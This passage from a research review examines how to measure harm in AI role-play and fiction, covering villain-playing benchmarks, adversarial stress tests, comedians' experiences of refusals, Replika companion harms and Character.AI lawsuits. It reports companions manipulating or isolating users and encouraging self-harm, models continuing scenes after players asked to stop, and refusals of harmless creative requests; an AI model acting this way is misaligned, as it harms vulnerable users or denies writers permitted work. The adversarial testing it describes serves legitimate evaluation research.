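Developers train models to be honest and considerate, but a convincing villain has to lie and act selfishly. Yi and colleagues argue that this safety training suppresses deceit more strongly than plain aggression, which would explain why models playing villains fall back on shouting.

The penalties for individual traits fit this account fairly well. Negative traits averaged a penalty of 3.41, against 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, the negative traits with the highest penalties were "hypocritical" (3.55), "deceitful" (3.54) and "selfish" (3.52). Claude models, which Yi and colleagues regard as strongly safety-trained, ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 models at playing villains, though they were near the top of a general chatbot ranking.

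Other results fit the safety-training explanation less well. "Loyal" had a penalty of 3.74 among villains, higher than any of those negative traits. Even its penalty among paragons (3.43) was higher than that of "cruel" among villains (3.33). Safety training doesn't obviously discourage loyalty. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 played villains worst, ranking below every Claude model, and Yi and colleagues don't suggest that these two had unusually strict safety training. They never compared the same model before and after such training, so their explanation is an inference from the pattern of scores.

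Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They used two versions of the open model OLMo 3.1, one from before and one from after a stage of preference training. This training teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer that people prefer. Both versions acted out scenes with three characters, and a judge scored fidelity on a different scale from the one Yi and colleagues used.

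Before preference training, casts with at most one immoral character scored 15.88 and casts with two or three scored 13.44, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. After training, casts with at most one rose slightly to 16.67, while casts with two or three fell to 7.01. Preference training therefore seems to have nearly halved the model's fidelity to immoral characters and barely changed its fidelity to the others.

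This is the best evidence so far for the safety-training account, though it comes from a single model family. Preference training also rewards many things besides safety, including pleasantness, and a later stage of training didn't close the gap. Some of the difficulty may come from the material, because immoral casts already did worse before preference training on two other measures, how human the characters seemed and how good the story was.

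Jun and colleagues also measured fidelity and harm with separate tools, which few others have done. They used GPT-4o to rate the acting and Llama Guard 4 to check each line for safety, with the preceding lines as context. When Qwen3-8B played immoral characters, Llama Guard flagged 0.3 percent of their lines. After the researchers adjusted the model to follow the immoral parts of each profile more closely, fidelity for immoral casts rose from 6.39 to 14.38, and the flagged share rose to only 0.69 percent.

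This is far below the platform study's 65.1 percent, but the two figures can't be compared directly because they come from different guard models and different kinds of text. A guard model seems to flag very little of what villains say to other characters in a story, whereas the platform characters were answering questions designed to draw out unsafe material. The requests probably affect the scores more than whether the character is a villain. Jun and colleagues caution that judging one line at a time can't detect persuasion that builds up over a long conversation, and that no real users took part.

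### Separate scores for fidelity and harm

In *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation*, Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues (2026) had one model play a role for ten turns while a second tried to make it fail, using tactics such as claims of authority or emotional appeals. An automated judge then gave the whole conversation separate scores for role fidelity and ethical deviation, meaning violations of the role's written rules.

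For a health assistant forbidden to diagnose or prescribe, fidelity fell from 0.742 under a single tactic to 0.531 under the full set, and ethical deviation rose from 0.094 to 0.287. The deviation score is twice the number of violations divided by the product of the number of replies and the number of rules, capped at 1. With ten replies and four rules, violations rose from about two per conversation to about six.

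The two scores are less independent than they look. Fidelity is calculated as

0.4 × rule-keeping + 0.3 × use of the role's vocabulary + 0.3 × staying in role,

so one more reply that breaks a rule once lowers fidelity by 0.04 and raises deviation by 0.05. The scores would move in opposite directions even if the model never stopped sounding like a health assistant. The judge also relies on key phrases. It treats "to be honest" as a sign that the model has abandoned its role, which would be unfair to a smooth-talking swindler.

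The overlap is defensible for the three roles in this test (a health assistant, a customer-support agent and a financial adviser) because keeping the rules is part of the job. By contrast, a fictional poisoner's own code may require murder, while the platform's rules forbid a working recipe for poison. To use the design for fiction, researchers would have to remove the rule-keeping term from fidelity and replace the key phrases with judgements of the character's behaviour.

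*RoleFUZZER* is better suited to fiction. Its fantasy villain has four separate requirements: to stay menacing, to stay in character, to respect the player's safety signals, and to keep the intensity right for the genre. Simulated players put pressure on each requirement in eight-turn conversations, and GPT-5 mini judged every reply against all four.

The models failed in opposite ways. Qwen3-32B overrode the player's safety signals in 58 percent of conversations and Gemma 4 31B in 62 percent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73 percent. These rates are high partly because the simulated players were looking for weaknesses. Claude's failures were also concentrated where players tried to pause or leave the scene, and a model playing a villain may be right to break character then.

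A single toxicity score would miss most of this. It might show that Claude's replies were milder, but not whether Claude had listened to the player or just spoiled the game. It also would not show that the other two models had continued after the player wanted them to stop, which is the more serious failure because it could distress a real player.

### What one unsafe rate mixes together

Suppose a user asks a model playing a villainous apothecary how to get rid of a rival. The table gives four possible answers, all of which a guard model might reasonably classify as unsafe.

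| Answer | Fit with the character | Who could get hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Boasts about past victims without naming a method | Good | Usually nobody |
| Calls the user a pathetic coward whom nobody would miss | Possibly good | The user, unless they wanted this kind of scene |
| Blames the rival's real ethnic group for the town's troubles | Depends on the character | Members of that group |
| Politely explains how to obtain and use a real poison | Possibly poor | People outside the story |

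A toxicity score would probably be highest for the second or third answer and lowest for the fourth, which is the most dangerous. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) cites research that found a similar problem in conversations written by language models, which contained threats in neutral language that surface measures of toxicity may miss.

An unsafe rate such as MD-Judge's can include the polite poisoner, but it counts all four answers equally. Two platforms could both score 65 percent, one with 60 points from boasting and 5 from usable instructions, and the other with the reverse. The first might need a content warning, while the second could help someone commit a crime.

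The 16 categories in the platform study only partly separate these. They record the subject of a question or answer, such as fraud or toxic content, but not whether an insult was aimed at the user or another character, or whether the advice would work. On the platforms, 7.7 percent of unsafe answers were toxic replies to questions about something else, compared with 3.2 percent for the general models. This may indicate unprompted abuse, but the category doesn't show whether the user was the target.

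A more useful breakdown would record several things about each answer, with more than one allowed to apply:

- whether the words suit the character, as a fidelity score that doesn't count towards safety
- whether the abuse is aimed at the user, and whether the user invited it or had asked for it to stop
- whether the answer demeans or threatens real people or groups
- whether its instructions would work outside the story, and how much damage they could do

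A platform could accept a high rate of villainous speech and still treat any usable instructions as a failure if tests reported a separate rate for each.

Much of this can be done with existing data, because Wei and colleagues have published all 160,000 answers with the characters' profiles and MD-Judge's assessments. Labelling a random sample of 600 unsafe answers would be enough to estimate each share to within about four percentage points. The labellers would need the profile to judge whether an answer suits the character. They should judge the instructions without it, because a working recipe for poison is equally dangerous whichever character gives it.

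## What writers and role-play users report

People who write with language models or talk to AI characters know things that testing the model can't show, such as whether a refusal spoiled their work or a friendly message harmed them. Their accounts help researchers look for harmless text with high toxicity scores and harmful text with low ones.

### What filtering blocked for comedians

For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, four Google DeepMind researchers ran workshops with 20 professional comedians, all of whom already used AI in their work. Ten took part at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten joined online. In each three-hour workshop, the comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and then discussed the experience as a group.

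Seven of the 20 comedians said that the models wouldn't help with subjects that are ordinary in a comedy club. Four couldn't get sexually suggestive material, three couldn't get offensive jokes and one couldn't get dark humour. One person made two of these complaints.

The comedian who wanted dark humour found that the model stopped producing anything, and guessed that it had classified the jokes as signs of suicidal intent. If so, the false alarm was hard to avoid, because someone in real danger might type much the same words and even present them as a joke.

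Other refusals are harder to defend. One comedian asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion instead. Another reported that the model wrote a monologue from the perspective of a white man, though the requests don't match exactly, since one was about a group and the other was in a character's voice. A third had to find substitutes for "white supremacy" and "terrorist", and suspected that such limits fall mostly on people of colour, who are more likely to want to write about these subjects.

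Filtering also interfered with how comedians work. They often write something too crude or cruel and decide later what to cut. One complained that the models start cutting "before you have a chance to explore".

None of the comedians quoted in the study seems to have asked for stricter filters, but some valued self-restraint. The one who complained about early cutting also described toning down material that marginalises people as a normal stage of writing. Another wanted performers to control any filters, and a third accepted responsibility for whatever reached the stage. One comedian came closest to arguing that the model should hold back, expecting an AI's attempt at such material to be offensive and "totally not fit for humanity". The researchers connect this to accountability, because comedians answer to an audience for their offensive language and a model doesn't.

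The study is only indirect evidence about toxicity scores, because a refusal can come from the model's own training as well as from a separate classifier, and the comedians could not tell which had stopped them. The researchers expected complaints about censorship and asked about moderation in the discussions, which they admit may have shaped the answers. Looser filters would not necessarily have produced good comedy. The models averaged 54.6 out of 100 as creative tools, where 50 is mediocre, and many comedians blamed bland writing and a lack of lived experience.

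### Refusals in newer writing tools

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have interviewed novelists, game writers or fan-fiction writers specifically about safety filters. The closest work on games is a set of design tasks for interactive stories. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) presents these tasks and reports refusals during its own tests. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Fable 5 classed four creative prompts as "violative cyber content" and did so again on several retries. The testers considered all these prompts harmless.

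Some refusals disappeared when the testers tried again, and others only after they added that the content was fictitious. Labeling content as fiction may therefore change a current system's decision, but this wasn't a controlled experiment. Since retrying alone sometimes worked, the successes after adding the label may be partly luck.

Some writers want limits on what models generate. One freelancer in *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) thought chatbots should not generate any harmful or biased content. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) treated refusal as a possible feature and collected 22 creative writers' reactions to refusals of innocuous requests. Those refusals were meant to make writers reflect on their reliance on AI, so the reactions can't show how often a safety filter is wrong.

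### Harmful conduct by AI companions

The opposite error is harder to notice, because a low score produces no warning for users to complain about. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) looked for harmful conduct directly instead of starting from flagged text. (This is a different team from the one that studied otome games.) The study used posts from a Reddit community for users of Replika, an app that plays a friend, mentor or romantic partner. Users there share screenshots of their chats, often with a comment on what happened.

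The team extracted 35,390 excerpts posted by 10,149 users between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers coded 2,000 of them and settled on 13 harmful behaviours in six categories, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. In total, 10,371 excerpts (29.3 percent) were labelled harmful. The last column of the table is inferred from the category definitions, not from classifier scores.

| Category | Share of harmful cases | Typical conduct | Does it need offensive words? |
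|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances, simulated violence or crime | No, though sexual or violent words are common |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity | No |
| False information | 18.7% | Wrong facts, misleading claims about being human-like | No |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults, prejudice | Usually |
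| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging either or making light of it | No |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Claims or hints of watching the user | No |

Verbal abuse and hate, the category closest to what toxicity scores detect, accounts for less than a tenth of the cases. Relational transgression, false information and privacy violations together make up 49 percent, all of which can occur without rude language. Some of the false information was trivial, such as a claim that the French Open is a golf tournament. If false information is excluded, relational transgression and privacy violations make up 37 percent of the remaining cases.

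The examples are often very mildly worded. A parent told Replika that their daughter had been bullied, and it replied that it was Monday and time to get back to work. When another user asked whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. In other chats, it expressed jealousy when users mentioned their human relationships. A user who mentioned a plan to die received gentle encouragement that would have been harmless in reply to almost any other plan.

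Zhang and colleagues also sort the chatbot's role in each case by who started the harmful behaviour. If the chatbot started it, the chatbot is a perpetrator when it carried out the behaviour itself and an instigator when it encouraged the user to do so. If the user started it, the chatbot is a facilitator when it helped and an enabler when it approved or failed to object. An enabler's reply may be a single cheerful phrase, so a classifier that scores only the chatbot's turns has almost nothing to detect.

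Replika users could be distressed even by role-play. Most of the physical aggression occurred in role-play, and one user was shocked when their character fell to the ground and Replika responded with extreme violence. A toxicity classifier would probably have caught that reply, but it might well have missed some of the infidelity. One user felt hurt and betrayed after Replika described affairs with others.

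The count of harmful cases probably includes some harmless play. In one popular challenge, users gave Replika virtual weapons to see what it would do, and some of them got the scene they had set up. The category for antisocial behaviour includes simulated crimes. The count also combines actual harm, where a user reported harm or expressed negative feelings, with potential harm, where the researchers thought the behaviour could have bad consequences.

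GPT-4o seems to have flagged harm more readily than the researchers did. They found it in 454 of their 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts, or 22.7 percent. The overall total implies that GPT-4o flagged it in about 29.7 percent of the other 33,390, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Lawsuits and official inquiries

Emotional manipulation is also a central allegation in lawsuits against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders, Google and Alphabet in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises the allegations that the chatbots fostered an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with the boy, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death.

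No court decided whether this was true. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records published by an app maker, describes the one substantive ruling. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and all claims against Alphabet, but let the rest of the case proceed. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim.

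Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about its defects, not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" it contained. The alleged defects included a lack of age verification and reporting tools, which scoring a transcript could not measure.

| Matter | Allegation or concern | Court finding on the facts | Status |
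|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia's suit | Chatbots contributed to a 14-year-old's death | None | Settled in principle in January 2026, dismissed in October |
| Three other family suits | Harm to minors | None | Settled, dismissed in October 2026 |
| Kentucky's suit | The product encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation and manipulation | None | Undecided in October 2026 |
| Investigations by several states | Potential consumer protection and privacy violations | None | 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the company's bankruptcy in October 2026 |

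The terms of Garcia's settlement aren't on the docket, and a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death. Moen found no case up to 25 October 2026 in which a court held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Florida and at least six other states have also sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, so far without a ruling.

Kentucky's suit suggests that the worst messages aren't always mild. Horwitz (2026), reporting for Reuters, describes an unredacted version that the state filed in October. In some of the alleged messages, chatbots mocked a user's appearance or were openly hostile, and a toxicity classifier would probably flag those. Another allegedly encouraged self-injury in the tone of friendly advice. It isn't clear how these chats came about, so outsiders can't tell whether a story preceded the messages.

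Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", which isn't an admission of harm. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company has chosen a buyer for the platform, and a court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December. The buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The attorneys general had warned that the company's limits on minors' access were voluntary and that a new owner could reverse them.

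### Why affectionate messages can score low

Suppose a character sends a lonely 14-year-old these messages over a month: "I missed you today." "You can tell me things you can't tell anyone else." "Let's keep this between us." "Skip the party and stay with me." None of them is rude, so few of Jigsaw's raters would have called them toxic, and a classifier trained on such labels learns to give them low scores.

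Perspective's criterion of driving people away is backwards in role-play, because affection and pressure to withdraw from friends can do harm by making someone stay.

Combining the scores doesn't help much, because if every message scores below 0.05, so do their average and maximum. Any harm depends on how the messages build up, how old the reader is and what the reader gives up because of them. Two adults in a long-distance relationship could exchange the same four messages and be happier for it. Secrecy may not appear in the transcript, since some Replika users hid the relationship from their human partners.

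A classifier that flagged all affection would be no better. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness and distress. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) focuses on a companion's traits. Assessing traits may suit this kind of harm better than scoring single messages, because a trait such as clinginess shows up over many conversations.

This counts against the discriminant validity of toxicity scores as measures of harm, because the scores largely track politeness. It also casts doubt on their criterion validity. If the users who suffer most receive mainly affection, while contented horror fans exchange threats, the correlation between scores and later distress could be close to zero or even negative. The abusive messages alleged in Kentucky would make the correlation more positive. Nobody seems to have scored conversations like these and compared the scores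 with what later happened to the users.

### Linking transcripts to outcomes

Self-selection makes all these reports poor evidence of how common either error is. Replika users post the exchanges that strike them, and lawsuits begin with an alleged injury. Suppose that only 1 percent of all Replika exchanges were harmful, but that users were 41 times as likely to post a harmful one as a harmless one. The harmful share of posted exchanges would then be

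(0.01 × 41) / (0.01 × 41 + 0.99) ≈ 0.29,

which is what Zhang and colleagues found. The figure of 41 is made up, but the real one is unknown. Replika had more than 10 million users by 2023, and only about one in a thousand of them appears in the sample. Neither the rate of unsafe answers on character platforms nor the flag rate for television scripts can fill the gap, because neither describes ordinary use.

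The cause of any distress is also disputed. People may turn to an AI companion because they are already lonely or depressed, which would link heavy use with distress even if the chats had no effect. Zhang and colleagues did not study the direct consequences for users, and the family suits ended before a court could weigh the evidence.

Linked data would help with both problems. With participants' consent, researchers could collect complete chats, including the dull ones, and ask every week about distress, loneliness and time spent with other people. They could then estimate

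distress next week = a + b × distress this week + c × toxicity score + d × pressure to withdraw,

where trained readers rate the pressure to withdraw from the transcript. If c were near zero and d clearly positive, toxicity scores would be missing something that predicts harm. A clearly positive c would be evidence of criterion validity. Including this week's distress reduces the risk of blaming the chats for a problem that was already there, but doesn't remove it. A stronger test would randomly give some adults a companion that never pressed them to stay.

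Such a study would have to rely on fairly common outcomes. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm in a year (again a made-up figure), researchers would expect only two cases among 20,000 people. Minors would be the hardest group to include, because researchers would need parental consent and a plan for intervening when a child seemed to be in danger.

Writers could keep a similar record of every refused request and what it was for. Independent readers would then judge whether each requested scene could have hurt anyone. The share of refusals they considered unnecessary would measure the problem the comedians complained about.

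## Measures built around harm

A harm-centred measure assesses who a text could hurt, how, and how badly. These measures differ mainly in how much information they require. Someone can tag a story for violence after reading only the story, but judging what a chatbot does to its user requires the whole conversation and some knowledge of the person. Measures that use more information tend to come closer to measuring harm, but researchers have tested them less.

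### Content descriptors

A content descriptor records what kind of material a work contains, so people can decide whether they want it. PEGI, the European rating system for video games, combines an age rating with descriptors for violence, sexual content, profanity, drugs, discrimination and gambling, according to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (2026), a study of song lyrics. A parent who minds gambling more than swearing can use these descriptors to choose a game. Descriptors can be very detailed. For each film in their collection, Nayeem and colleagues record how many subtitle lines contain each of four kinds of bad language.

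Archive of Our Own, a fan-run library of fan fiction, relies on its authors to label their work. An author can warn of major character death, underage sex, rape or graphic violence, state that none of these applies, or decline to say (Wolska, Schröder and colleagues, 2022, *Trigger Warnings*). Authors can also add tags in their own words, which volunteers partly standardise.

*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) counts 36 kinds of warning on works from this site. Pornography is the most common, with 174,391 works, followed by violence with 42,084. Abusive language, the closest to what toxicity classifiers detect, is tenth with 18,708, or about 3 percent of all the warnings. Writers also warn readers about much that has little to do with rudeness, such as childbirth, which has warnings on 12,132 works.

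A tag shows that a text contains something, but not that it hurts anyone. Wolska and colleagues quote the scene in which Gretel burns the witch alive in her oven. The scene is clearly violent, yet most children hear it without lasting distress.

Software can assign these tags, with mixed results. Wolska and colleagues trained two classifiers to predict the violence warning, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.585 to 0.798. The older method, which uses the words and word pairs in a whole story, almost always scored higher than BERT, a neural network that processed only the first 512 tokens. Half the stories were more than four times that long.

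On a test set where one work in five carried the warning, the older method found 77 percent of the violent works, and 62 percent of its flags were correct. Only about 7.3 percent of the works on the site carry the warning. At the same error rates, the method would correctly flag 0.073 × 0.767 ≈ 5.6 percent of all works and wrongly flag 0.927 × 0.117 ≈ 10.8 percent, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. The real share could be lower, because the team chose stories whose other tags made them easy to tell apart, or higher, because some writers of violent stories decline to warn.

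Age ratings are harder still to predict. In *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction*, Qiao and Pope (2022) couldn't get an F1 above 0.4 when sorting passages by the site's ratings. They then read 20 works rated "General Audiences" and thought 15 of them unsuitable for that rating, citing illness, death, dating and slang, among other things. One example was a tender farewell to a woman facing death. Many readers would accept a "General Audiences" rating for that work, so the fan fiction writers' ratings may be wrong less often than the count suggests.

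Classifiers have similar trouble with mild material in mobile apps. In *QwenSafe* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, since superseded, found only 14 percent of mildly violent apps, though it was right 90 percent of the time when it applied that label. The study's own model found 32 percent of them, but was right 36 percent of the time when it applied the label.

The right threshold for a descriptor depends on how it will be used. Wiegmann and colleagues recommend giving a warning when even one of three raters wants it, but requiring two or three votes before a moderation tool acts. Moderation needs the higher threshold because an unnecessary removal deprives the writer of an audience, while an unnecessary warning only takes a moment of a reader's time. With a one-vote threshold, 46 percent of their fan-fiction passages need a label, compared with 23 percent under a majority rule.

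### Stance

Descriptors can't distinguish a novel that condemns a massacre from one that celebrates it. Measures of stance are meant to make this distinction by assessing whether a text endorses what it depicts or responds to.

*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measures whether chatbots agree with offensive comments. The researchers had two language models add a reply to each of 2,000 Reddit threads, then asked five crowd workers whether every comment was offensive and whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards each earlier comment. A reply such as "Exactly, they're all like that" can endorse an earlier insult without containing a rude word. Among human replies, 42 percent of those to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13 percent of those to safe comments. Both models were also about twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with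 a safe one.

Filtering for bad words had done little to prevent this. The developers of one model, DialoGPT, had removed threads containing offensive phrases from its training data, but it still produced 179 offensive replies in 2,000 threads. Only 3 percent of those replies contained profanity.

Stance is hard to measure, though. The workers gave the same label 85 percent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.22, because most pairs of comments are neutral and raters would often agree by chance. The best classifier's macro F1 of 0.53 overstates how well it detects stance, because it averages 0.92 for neutral pairs with 0.35 for agreement and 0.32 for disagreement.

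Baheti and colleagues didn't take the further step of applying this to fiction. When a henchman says "Yes, my lord" to a villain, one character agrees with another, but the author may not agree with either. The author's view may depend on a final chapter in which the villain's plans collapse. A thread of k comments has k(k − 1)/2 pairs to label, so a novel with 1,000 lines of dialogue would have 499,500, and labelling all of them might still not reveal that view. Raters would do better to judge the whole work once, though a role-play still in progress has no ending to judge.

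Some moderation scales already account for whether a text endorses the harm it depicts. *BingoGuard* (2025) describes a guard model with graded risk levels. Its violence scale assigns level 2 to fictional or real accounts that are not extremely graphic and don't glorify the violence. Level 3 covers glorification, direct instructions for hurting people and descriptions of extreme violence. An anti-war novel that describes extreme violence could therefore share a level with a guide to assault, although it neither glorifies violence nor teaches anyone how to commit it.

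Chatbots often mention violence in their answers about unchallenged classics. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that chatbots already weigh the purpose of the violence, but the wars in those books could explain the mentions just as well.

Even a perfect reading of stance would miss some harm. A thriller can condemn poisoning and still print a recipe that works.

### Dangerous information and real people

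For dangerous information, a measure should capture how much closer a text brings someone to causing real damage than they could get without it. A rater should see the instructions with the story removed, then judge whether they are accurate, complete enough to follow and hard to find elsewhere.

That judgement requires specialists, who could let others verify their scores only by publishing the material they want to keep out of circulation. Rating one reply at a time also misses a user who collects the steps of a method across several innocent-looking scenes.

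To judge whether a story injures someone it depicts, a rater must know whether that person exists, whether readers would recognise them and whether the damaging claim is false. None of this is in the text. To measure harm to a group, researchers could randomly give readers one of two versions of the same story, one with a thieving people who resemble a real minority and one without, and compare attitudes to that minority afterwards. This experiment would measure the effect of reading one story once. It would probably miss the slower effect of meeting the same stereotype in hundreds of stories, and a shift too small to detect in 200 readers might still matter if the story became a bestseller.

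### Effects over a conversation

The last measure covers harm to the user over a whole relationship with a chatbot, which may last months. Harm here means a change for the worse in the user's mood, behavior or ties to other people that the chats helped to cause. Raters need the full chat history and the user's age, and preferably the user's own reports, because the chatbot behavior that distresses companion users often involves no offensive words.

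Long histories are hard for software to judge. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's rules for its models, notes that when a ChatGPT conversation is too long for the model to process, the system keeps the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what it has dropped. An automated judge with the same limit could read a possessive message from June without seeing the messages from March that made it effective.

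This measure is the closest of the group to what people usually mean by harm, and it is also the least developed. No one seems to have validated such a score against what later happened to users.

### How developers' policies treat fiction

Developers' policies on what their models may write are a natural place to look for a definition of harm. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists harm minimization among five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as keeping within fixed safety limits and considering the likely consequences of a model's actions. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what people want.

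Earlier versions show how such principles apply to stories. The 2025 Spec ranked instructions by authority. Avoiding swearing was only a guideline, so a user could override it implicitly by asking for a realistic pirate. Rules against helping with serious violence had the highest authority, and no user or developer could change them. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version prohibited sexual content involving minors outright and restricted hazardous information, but allowed erotica and gore in appropriate contexts. The model could still transform hazardous text that a user supplied, presumably because the user already had it.

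These details may have changed since, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, which are common in fiction.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies more on weighing reasons. It doesn't count role-play as lying when the user has set it up. When a writer wants a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude is supposed to weigh the value of the creative work against the chance that someone could use the information to do harm. This leaves more room for an unusual novel than a fixed rule would, but makes it harder for an outsider to predict Claude's response or score its compliance.

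AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts unsafe replies into hazard categories such as violent crime, hate, defamation and self-harm. These categories help identify who might get hurt, but they aren't enough to determine whether a murderer's monologue in a play belongs under violent crime.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies track harm more closely than toxicity scores do. In OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the default against swearing, which reliably raises toxicity scores, was among the easiest to override, while usable instructions for violence, which can be polite, fell under the strictest rules. But a policy violation isn't always harmful. One stated goal of the Spec was to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage, and a story could embarrass the company without hurting anyone.

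### Requirements for a successor to Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues drew up ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective. Five concern governance, such as independence from any one company and funding from several institutions. The other five are technical. The right-hand column of the table applies them to fiction, which Hartmann and colleagues don't discuss separately.

| Requirement | What it asks for | What it could mean for fiction |
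|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version of the model, data and metric | A publisher can rescore a disputed chapter years later |
| Validity | A stated construct, and the limits of its use | The documentation states whether anyone has tested the tool on stories |
| Contextuality | Speaker, target and prior context as input | The tool receives the character, the responsible writer or user, and the plot so far |
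| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree | A scene that divides readers looks different from one that nobody minds |
| Multilinguality | Separate validation for every language | A translated novel doesn't become safer or more dangerous in translation |

Contextuality matters most for fiction, where "speaker" has to cover both the character who says the line and the person who chose to write or request it. "Target" also needs a field for whether the target exists. If any of this information is missing, Hartmann and colleagues want the tool to report the gap instead of scoring the text as though context made no difference. A tool given a threat with no context would return something like "speaker and target unknown" along with its score.

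A measure of harm would have to report severity separately from the share of readers who expect harm. If three in ten readers think a scene could do harm, the score could be 0.3 whether those readers expect mild discomfort or a suicide.

The last requirement answers a real failure. Perspective gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no existing classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's construct. OpenAI can change the model behind its endpoint's "latest" label, and operators of guard models rarely keep careful track of versions of the policies they write. Richer input also creates a privacy problem, since a system with information about the speaker, the target and the history holds far more personal data, which could include a year of a user's confidences to a companion. The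 requirements are proposals, and nobody has yet built and tested a tool that meets them all.

### Scoring five outputs with a rubric

A rubric can combine several of these measures, as in this invented example. Raters first identify who could get hurt and who is likely to read the text. They then rate the worst realistic outcome from 0 (none) to 4 (death), with 2 for lasting distress or damage to a reputation and 3 for serious injury. Finally, they rate how likely that outcome is with this audience, from 0 (no realistic route) through 1 (remote) and 2 (plausible) to 3 (probable). An output counts as harmful if severity and likelihood are both at least 2, or if severity is 4 and likelihood is at least 1.

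| Output | Target | Audience | Severity | Likelihood | Harmful? | Probable toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pirate threatens to gut a rival captain | Imaginary | Adult who asked for the scene | 0 | 0 | No | High |
| A villain goes on tormenting the user, who has asked to stop | The user | Distressed adult | 2 | 3 | Yes | High |
| A polite chemist explains a working method for making a lethal poison | People outside the story | Anyone | 4 | 1 | Yes | Low |
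| A real shopkeeper, named in a sketch, confesses to invented thefts | A real person | The user alone | 2 | 1 | No, unless published | Low |
| A companion urges the user to drop friends and keep the chats secret | The user | A 14-year-old | 3 | 2 | Yes | Low |

The same words can get a different verdict when the audience field changes. If the user posts the shopkeeper sketch to a local forum, the likelihood rises to 2 and the sketch counts as harmful. If an adult novelist had requested the companion's lines as dialogue for a manipulative character, their likelihood might fall to 0. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) already distinguishes between audiences, announcing separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

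The numbers for severity and likelihood are only ordered labels, so multiplying them doesn't give a meaningful ranking. A remote chance of death (4 × 1) would get the same score as a plausible blow to a reputation (2 × 2). The decision rule avoids this problem, but its verdicts can change abruptly. If a rater thought that nobody would ever use the chemist's method, the likelihood would drop to 0 and the verdict would be reversed. Raters usually know less about likelihood than about the other fields.

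### An invented test of 1,000 role-play outputs

Suppose raters apply such a rubric to 1,000 role-play outputs and find 20 harmful, and a toxicity classifier flags 300 of the outputs, including 8 of the 20 harmful ones.

| | Harmful by rubric | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 292 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 688 | 700 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 300 outputs the classifier flags, 8 are harmful and 292 are false alarms, a precision of 2.7 percent. It misses 12 of the 20 harmful outputs, so its recall is 40 percent.

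Before anyone looks at the score, an output has a 2 percent chance of being harmful. A flag raises that to 2.7 percent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 12/700, or 1.7 percent, so neither result should change the estimate much. Flagging 300 outputs at random would catch 6 of the 20 harmful ones on average. More than a fifth of the time, it would catch at least 8, the same number as the classifier, so this test can't show that the classifier beats chance.

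Accuracy would obscure these results, because the classifier labels 69.6 percent of the outputs correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would get 98 percent right.

The recall figure is imprecise because it is based on only 20 harmful cases. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 61 percent. Real classifiers may do much better or worse than this one, and it would take a proper study to find out.

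### Steps in a validation study

1. State the claim. "This score measures harm" is too vague to test. "Among adults using this role-play app, replies scoring above 0.8 are at least five times as likely as other replies to be harmful by our rubric" could turn out to be false.

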